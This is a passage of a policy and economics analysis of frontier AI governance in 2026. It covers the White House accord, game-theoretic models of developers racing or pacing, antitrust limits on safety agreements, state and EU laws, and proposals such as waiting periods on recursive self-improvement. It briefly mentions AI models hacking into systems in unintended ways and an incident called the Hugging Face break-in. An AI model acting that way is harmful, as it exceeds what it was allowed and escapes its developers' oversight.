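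Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Altman agreed with pacing and promised to admit evaluators, which any company can do by itself.

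Seventeen days later President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were among those who attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main promises. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and will make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any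 problems. The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices.

These promises leave a great deal to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four promises limits a model's capability, training compute or release date, so a company could keep them all without slowing down.

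Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation. The FTC might pursue a company for falsely telling customers that an auditor had approved its controls, but not for skipping the audit. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an auditor can satisfy the accord with an occasional visit, while an embedded evaluator is supposed to be there constantly. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

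### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study whether two firms that care only about profit could restrain themselves without a law. In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed, g, that is slower than full speed.

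A disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm's capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.

The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means moving at speed g along the threshold. Write λ for the yearly rate of disaster while they race, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same at any distance above the threshold. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. The results are:

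- Only racing is stable if λ < (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both racing and pacing are stable if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Only pacing is stable if λ > (1 − g)α.

The term 1 − g is the progress a firm gives up each year by pacing. If both firms pace, each loses only α − β in profit growth per unit of progress given up, because its rival's restraint offsets part of the loss. A firm that paces alone loses the full α. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile at a lower level of risk than pacing alone.

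Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. A year of full-speed work then raises a firm's profit by about half, and a year of its rival's work cuts it by about a fifth. The boundaries are at yearly rates of 10 and 20 percent. The last column of the table concerns secrecy and is for the case where the firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | What is stable if each firm can see the other's progress | How long a firm could hide its progress before pacing breaks down |
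|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | Pacing is never stable |
| 11% | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | About 4 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any length of time |

The top row is the most worrying. Hardly anyone outside the industry would accept a 5 percent annual chance of a disaster that killed millions, but these firms count only their own lost profits, so the risk is too small to make them slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses.

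In the middle rows, the firms are in a stag hunt, where each gains from slowing down only if the other does too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then races again, and ends up 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Both firms will stay slow if each expects the other to do the same and to respond to any betrayal by racing forever.

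Faster safety research makes an agreement between developers easier to keep, because a firm that sticks to the threshold then gives up less progress. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both boundaries, to 5 and 10 percent. Public money for safety research might therefore help sustain an agreement, as well as making the developers' models safer.

Two of the results raise difficulties for the 2026 proposals. In the pattern of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh examine, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its lead. But Amodei hopes coordinated pacing can spare developers any loss of commercial advantage. The other result is that if capability is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing. Amodei believes safety work is already falling behind, and if he is right,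 a late agreement may be harder to sustain than an early one.

The model has only two firms, and nothing they do affects how fast safety research advances. Nobody has measured α, β or λ for real developers, so we don't know which row of the table describes the industry. The model does show that warnings about risk can change what firms are willing to do, provided the firms believe them.

### Why secret progress undermines restraint

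The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. But real developers use their best models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay during which a firm's new capability stays hidden and earns nothing. If a firm secretly races through an eight-month delay while its rival paces at half speed, it gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

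At an 11 percent rate of disaster, pacing in the example survives only if firms can hide their progress for about eight months or less. At 15 percent, it survives even if they can hide it for four years, because the danger of a race is enough to deter cheating. If firms can hide their progress for any length of time, racing by both also becomes stable, however high the risk, under the looser test that the paper uses for this case.

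Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay or remove it. Whether they would depends on who receives their findings. If an evaluator reports only to the company that admitted it, rivals know no more than before. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so they may improve its controls without reassuring anyone else that it is keeping to an agreed pace. Rivals would need to know roughly how capable each other's unreleased models are. An evaluator could tell them by sharing each model's score on a common set of tests, without revealing how the model was built.

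In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, openness about capability could make a race more dangerous. The two results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust their speed at any time, so they can use information to punish cheating, which gives each firm a reason not to cheat. Publishing test scores without any agreement to slow down might still make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

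### An earlier list of conditions

In a less mathematical account, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another to do so and when all of them gain a lot from it. They argued that it also helps if each developer would lose little when others let it down and gain little by cheating, and if everyone would suffer badly when nobody cooperates.

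Most of these conditions have a counterpart in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For example, the rate of disaster determines how badly everyone suffers from a race, and the period of secrecy affects how much a developer gains by cheating. The accounts differ most over trust. Askell and colleagues treat it as something developers can build by working together on research and accepting outside oversight. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, trust determines the outcome only when the risk is in the middle range. At the 5 percent rate in the example, a firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would keep its word.

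Events in 2026 affected the chances of an agreement to slow down in opposite ways. The Hugging Face break-in made the shared danger easier to believe in. But AI that helps build better AI increases the reward for cheating, because a developer could use a few months of secret progress to make further progress. The employees' request for monitoring tools addresses this incentive to cheat more directly than public endorsements do.

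### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

Competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, including those that fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output. A court would be much less likely to see a plan to fund safety research together that way if each company set its own timetable.

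An agreement to slow down could violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price because it believed cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so an industry that thought competition dangerous had to make that argument to Congress.

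The courts have reason to be strict, since competitors can also agree to be less safe. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. People who breathed the exhaust would have been better off if the car makers had competed harder.

Much cooperation is probably lawful already. Each developer can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts cited an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects joint research, though only partially, according to Holland & Knight. A shared test is easier to defend than a shared timetable. The difficult case is a capability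 checkpoint, a safety standard that may delay every developer's next model for months.

This helps explain an apparent disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the companies needed no waiver to do so. Both could be right if Lehane meant talks about safety methods and Amodei meant talks about limits on speed.

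The Trump administration has responded coldly. Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In August, he had told a conference that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and counted their almost weekly releases as a healthy sign (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Neither appears to have granted one.

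A friendlier administration could promise not to prosecute, but customers and rivals could still sue for three times their losses unless Congress changed the law. Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this kind of official approval gave them no immunity. A law that itself limited the pace of development would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement.

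### The European rule

An American exemption would not bind the European Union, where all the leading developers sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m under this rule for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

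Article 101 also has a general exception for any agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used the exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society, such as less pollution from power stations, were more than seven times the extra cost.

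The washing machine decision is encouraging for a safety agreement, because most of those benefits went to outsiders. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements are more cautious. Under them, benefits to society count only as far as the product's buyers share in them, and those buyers must gain enough to make up for what they lose. If the Commission applied the same test to AI, developers would have to show that their customers gained enough from a safer world to make up for waiting longer for better models. They could argue that a catastrophe would harm their customers too, but they would still need a credible estimate of its probability.

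Developers would also have to show that a joint slowdown was indispensable, and the Commission could reply that a public rule would achieve the same result. A minimum test that every model must pass is easier to justify than a common release date, because a company that makes its model safe sooner can still release it sooner.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies and leave the field to Anthropic and other established developers. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic adopts embedded evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. Il Foglio also borrows economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes rules that both moralists and profiteers support, as both groups once supported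 bans on Sunday alcohol sales. It says that in this case one person plays both roles.

The cost of compliance supports this objection. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the yearly cost is $200m, which Anthropic earned in little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026. A young company with $100m in annual revenue could not pay it. Amodei answers that the rules should apply to frontier companies, which would spare most newcomers. But a challenger would have to start paying just as it became a serious threat to the leaders.

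A limit on capability could have the opposite effect. If the leading developers must wait at a checkpoint while the others keep advancing toward it, the gap closes, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Incumbents who wanted only to protect their position would choose expensive audits and no limit on capability, a combination closer to the accord than to Amodei's plan.

Even so, a joint slowdown could be profitable, because developers would spend less on training and could sell their existing models for longer. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive because development in it costs nothing. An outsider could not easily tell whether two companies were slowing down because they feared a catastrophe or because they wanted less competition. Amodei has said that the most effective form of pacing is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies". A limit that officials set,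 monitor and can remove would be harder to abuse than one the companies ran themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

### Would it shut out open models?

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it, so a standard that required continuous monitoring could exclude open models. The American Conservative suggests that this would suit Anthropic and OpenAI, since free models may become their strongest competitors.

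Competitors have abused safety standards in this way before. In the case behind *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model code. The safety code was an effective way to exclude a rival product because some people had genuine worries about burning plastic. The Supreme Court allowed the plastic pipe maker's antitrust suit against one of the steel companies to stand.

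Open models can also pose a real danger. If a downloadable model turned out to help people make biological weapons, nobody could recall it. That risk justifies a strict test before release for any model with such abilities, open or closed, but not monitoring rules for weaker models that could not do comparable harm. The companies that sell closed models should have little say in deciding which models need the strict test, but the accord leaves its standards to meetings of the signatories.

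### Would it hand the lead to China?

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto himself thinks China is so far behind that the West would keep its lead even if it slowed down.

If Chinese developers don't slow down, American developers can delay their own progress by no more than their lead without falling behind. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and drop to half speed while the Chinese continue at full speed. The Chinese would catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans would have delayed their progress by nine months. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead at least that long, or some way to slow China down as well.

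Amodei proposes to keep advanced chips out of China while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz supports three bills in Congress with the same aim. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves. The arithmetic above assumes that they could do so at full speed. If much of their progress comes from following American work, they would also slow down as they caught up.

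Chip controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A government that believes this has little reason to let foreign inspectors examine its developers' computers. Amodei welcomed the hotline that the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help after an incident, but an agreement on pace would require each side to know how capable the other's unreleased models are.

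## Which safety decisions do laws now take from the firms?

A law can set the same limits for every developer without relying on trust between rivals or an exemption from antitrust rules. By December 2026, though, the main laws for frontier AI mostly required developers to describe their safety measures, report serious incidents and, in one state, pay for an audit. Developers still decided how much to spend on safety, which models to train and how to use them internally.

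### Five laws compared

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating developers of frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The laws place more duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue is above $500m. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws cover developers whose models are available in those states, wherever they are based. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's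 SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. A second California law, SB 813, creates a scheme for approving private auditors.

| Law | Disclosure | Independent audit | Required safety level | Can officials block a model? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents to officials, summary of training data to the public | Not routine, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, with no fixed level | Release: yes. Purely internal use: generally no | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
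| California SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents within 15 days | None | Only what the developer's own framework promises | No | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California, but incidents within 72 hours | None | As in California | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, but incidents within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | As in California | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
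| California SB 813 | Approved auditors report on their methods | Voluntary | None | No | None for developers, but auditors can lose their approval |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the states' reporting deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied New York's fines.

None of the five laws sets a minimum for safety spending. New York and Illinois charge developers fees, but these fund the states' own supervision, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement comes closest to a spending minimum, because it makes developers buy a specific safety service.

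In the three states, a developer largely sets its own standard. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the failures that can lead to a fine in Illinois, such as missing the audit, hiding an incident or not following the developer's own framework. Illinois could therefore fine a developer that promises eight weeks of testing and does six, but not one that does only the four weeks it promised. The yearly audit has the same weakness, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. Developers in California must publish and justify major changes to their frameworks but don't need permission to make them.

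The fines are also small. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1m about every eight minutes. If its six-week delay cost $1.6bn in sales, as in the earlier illustration, each day cost about $38m. A $3m fine would therefore not persuade a company that cared only about money to wait even one day. At the same rate of revenue, the European maximum for Anthropic would be about $2bn, enough to affect such a decision. The American laws may still matter in court, because breaking a safety law can help a victim prove negligence.

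Outsiders cannot enforce the state laws. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws, while California lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for raising safety concerns. Such employees may be the main source of information about how developers use their models internally. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the Illinois law as requiring developers' frameworks to address the risk from internal use, but state officials have no power to stop a developer from using a model in its own research.

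The European law is stronger because the Commission can reject a developer's judgment and order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Until then, developers have a lot of discretion. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to proceed if a model doesn't meet them.

American state legislatures have twice passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a similar ban and fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

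### Why a tax on harm is not enough

A government could instead charge developers for the harm their models do and let them choose their own precautions. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Liability works in much the same way, except that the money goes to the victims.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but developers tend to be more optimistic. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $100m, and the regulator expects it to do $150m of harm to others while the developer expects only $60m. If the tax equals the harm that actually occurs, the developer expects to keep $40m and releases the model. Unlike a judgment-proof firm, it could pay the full $150m, but it doesn't expect to owe that much.

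The regulator could solve this by charging $150m before release, based on its own estimate. The harder problem is how many people should test an AI system before the developer decides whether to release it to everyone. More testers make it more likely that the developer learns how dangerous the system is, but they also cause more harm during the test. The best number of testers is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

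or κ if the formula gives more than that. Here κ is the number of testers that would settle the question for certain, N is the whole population, and α sets how quickly the chance of an answer rises with the number of testers. Λ is the value of the answer to each member of the population, divided by the harm from each tester.

Suppose a million people might use a system, and knowing whether it is safe would be worth $1 to each of them. Testing it on 10,000 people would always give the answer. With α at 0.5, testing it on 2,500 would give the answer half the time. If the regulator estimates correctly that each tester causes $100 of expected harm, the best number is 2,500, where the test does $250,000 of expected harm and is worth $500,000 on average. A developer that expected only $50 of harm per tester would use all 10,000. That test would do $1m of expected harm by the regulator's estimate,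 which is as much as the answer is worth.

A tax could correct this only if the regulator tailored it to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe. Developers would have a reason to overstate their pessimism, because that would lower their tax. A single tax rate would lead the more optimistic developers to test on too many people and the more cautious ones to test on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. If the risk looks high, the regulator first limits the test to 2,500 people, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. If the risk looks low, the regulator allows immediate release. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will test on as many people as the rule allows. The UK's financial regulator has run a similar scheme for new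 financial products since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it.

The result depends on the model's assumption that the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule keeps useful products off the market. Competition may make this problem worse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Callander and Li (2024), who found that more competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed firms, so regulators approve fewer beneficial products.

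The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the system. A limit on customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the AI models involved had any customers. To address that kind of risk, a regulator would have to set conditions on training and internal testing. None of the five laws requires a staged release, although the Commission's power to withdraw an AI model resembles the second stage.

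### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which one company makes a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as giving advice in hospitals. The companies share the revenue, and each decides how much to improve the product's safety and performance. The model maker decides first.

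In the main numerical example, revenue rises by one unit for each unit of safety, and each company gets half. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety to the product, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator then requires the adapting company to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The model maker can now add no safety, knowing that the adapting company must supply the full 0.4 or leave the market. The maker's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs and comes out slightly ahead. Total safety falls by a fifth. The formulas imply that any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers total safety. A requirement above 0.5 raises it unless the requirement is so strict that the companies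 give up on the product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise in this way and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, at least one weak rule on the adapting company would backfire. The same problem occurs in simulations where the companies negotiate how to share the revenue. It does not occur when the rule applies only to the model maker.

Strong rules on both companies can raise both safety and profits. In the example, the best combination of rules requires the model maker to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company then adds 0.5, so safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this with an informal promise, because each would gain by doing less than it had agreed.

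In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum never lowers safety investment, which seems to be because the adapting firms respond differently. Tsoy's travel agencies have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall left by the provider. If the target is 0.5, a legal minimum of 0.4 changes nothing, because the agencies would reach 0.5 even if the provider did less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the adapting company adds 0.25 wherever it starts, so without a rule the product would reach only 0.25 if the maker did nothing. The legal minimum guarantees the maker a better product than that, which makes doing nothing profitable. The payments also differ, because Tsoy's agencies bargain over the access fee after seeing how safe the model is, so a provider that cuts safety can charge less for access.

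Which model is more accurate depends on whether companies that adapt AI aim for a set standard or make whatever improvements seem cheap enough. A hospital with a fixed limit on dangerous errors would behave like Tsoy's agencies. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the three states' frontier laws avoid the problem by placing their duties on the developer that trains the model. The danger is greater for laws that regulate only particular uses of AI.

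### Private regulators and how to pay them

Government agencies may lack the staff and expertise to keep up with AI. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators could choose their own methods and would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to meet the targets.

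Private regulators could compete by being lenient, as New York's garages did with emissions tests. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and revoking the licences of regulators that miss the targets. The scheme therefore still needs a capable public agency, though the agency would supervise only a few private regulators and would not have to write every technical rule.

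In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a simulation to test how the government should pay the private regulators. The simulated companies and regulators gradually copied whichever strategies earned the most. Paying regulators only when they caught a violation made the scheme unstable. Companies learned to behave safely when their regulator was thorough, so thorough regulators had no violations to catch and earned nothing. Regulators then stopped investing in better methods, and companies went back to behaving unsafely.

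The researchers recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is $10m a year and thorough inspection costs $3m. A thorough regulator whose client behaves well would earn $7m, but would lose $3m if the government paid only when regulators found violations. A careless regulator saves the $3m, and its client cuts corners. If the government has a 50 percent chance of discovering this, the careless regulator can expect to earn $5m. If the chance is 20 percent, it can expect $8m, which is more than the thorough regulator earns. In this example, the government has to discover more than 30 percent of missed violations to make thorough inspection more profitable, so it has to do some inspecting itself.

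California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, uses some of the same ideas but is much weaker. The law's text, as posted on GovBuddy (*SB 813*), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will approve "independent verification organizations", private auditors with expertise in AI risk. These auditors must manage conflicts of interest. A developer may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency will also set procedures for suspending auditors that prove incompetent or misleading.

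Developers do not have to hire an auditor, however, and those that do can choose a lenient one. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk for auditors to enforce, and it does not pay them for being vigilant. The ban on paying auditors for favorable results helps only a little, because a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

An earlier version of the bill, from January 2026, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, which summarizes a still earlier version, suggests that certification might have protected developers from lawsuits. Under the signed law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but does not have to accept it as proof that the developer took care. Without protection from lawsuits, developers have less reason to volunteer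 for an audit, but victims can still argue that the audit was inadequate.

Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws may be more useful if other governments require audits. The Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and California's approval could help them find a competent one.

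### Five principles and a ban

The proposals before lawmakers would go much further than these laws. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", with five principles.

- Developers would assess the risks of frontier models during training and internal use as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models and could block a release or a training run.
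- Outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each developer.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.
- An agency could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

A newsletter post by Parekh (2026) in *AI* describes the second and fifth principles together as close to "a license to train". Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. In September he also suggested limiting the computing power developers use to research new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, while a limit on computing power slows every developer, however careful it is.

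The fourth principle is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose it takes six months to build a new model with the help of the previous one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine months. If automation later cut the work to one month, the cycle would take about four months with the wait, so progress would slightly more than double in speed instead of increasing sixfold. The actual slowdown might be smaller, because developers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

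Some safety researchers think the rule is too weak. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The plan allows a qualified agency to extend the waiting periods, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how often the agency extended them.

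Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Developers would share these limits and raise them only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that the statement includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI has said elsewhere that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, but a developer that exceeded the statement's limits would face no penalty.

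The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would leave developers the least choice. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive rules in place. Amodei opposes a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

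The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether anyone can measure danger in advance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one at a time cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what a model might do later. If they are right, an approval would show only that the agency had found no problem. A ban would not rely on approvals, but officials would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, and developers would dispute the tests. The pause would be easier to enforce if it covered all training above a certain amount of computing power, but would then also stop some harmless work.

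### Should federal law replace state law?

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a tax bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* describes a newspaper article in which Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have left the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states kept passing them.

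Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell the same models everywhere and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The strictest state could in effect set policy for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. But conflicts between the state laws are minor so far. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law largely follows those of California and New York, apart from the audit. A developer can comply with different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

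Amodei now wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards, so that states could add stricter rules in most areas. He and Mowshowitz both oppose any weakening of developers' liability. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on matters such as content labels and deepfakes, where differences between states could be a nuisance, but not on the safety of frontier models. That distinction makes sense if the main danger is that Congress will pass a weak law and fail to update it, because states could respond to new risks while Congress was still debating them.

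Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, says Anthropic's lobbying has not matched this position. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Amodei has said he intends to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities, so Anthropic could answer this criticism in the next Congress.

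Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Who might capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some critics of AI regulation fear that it would have this effect, and others fear that a captured agency would approve whatever the large developers wanted to do, though the same agency could do both.

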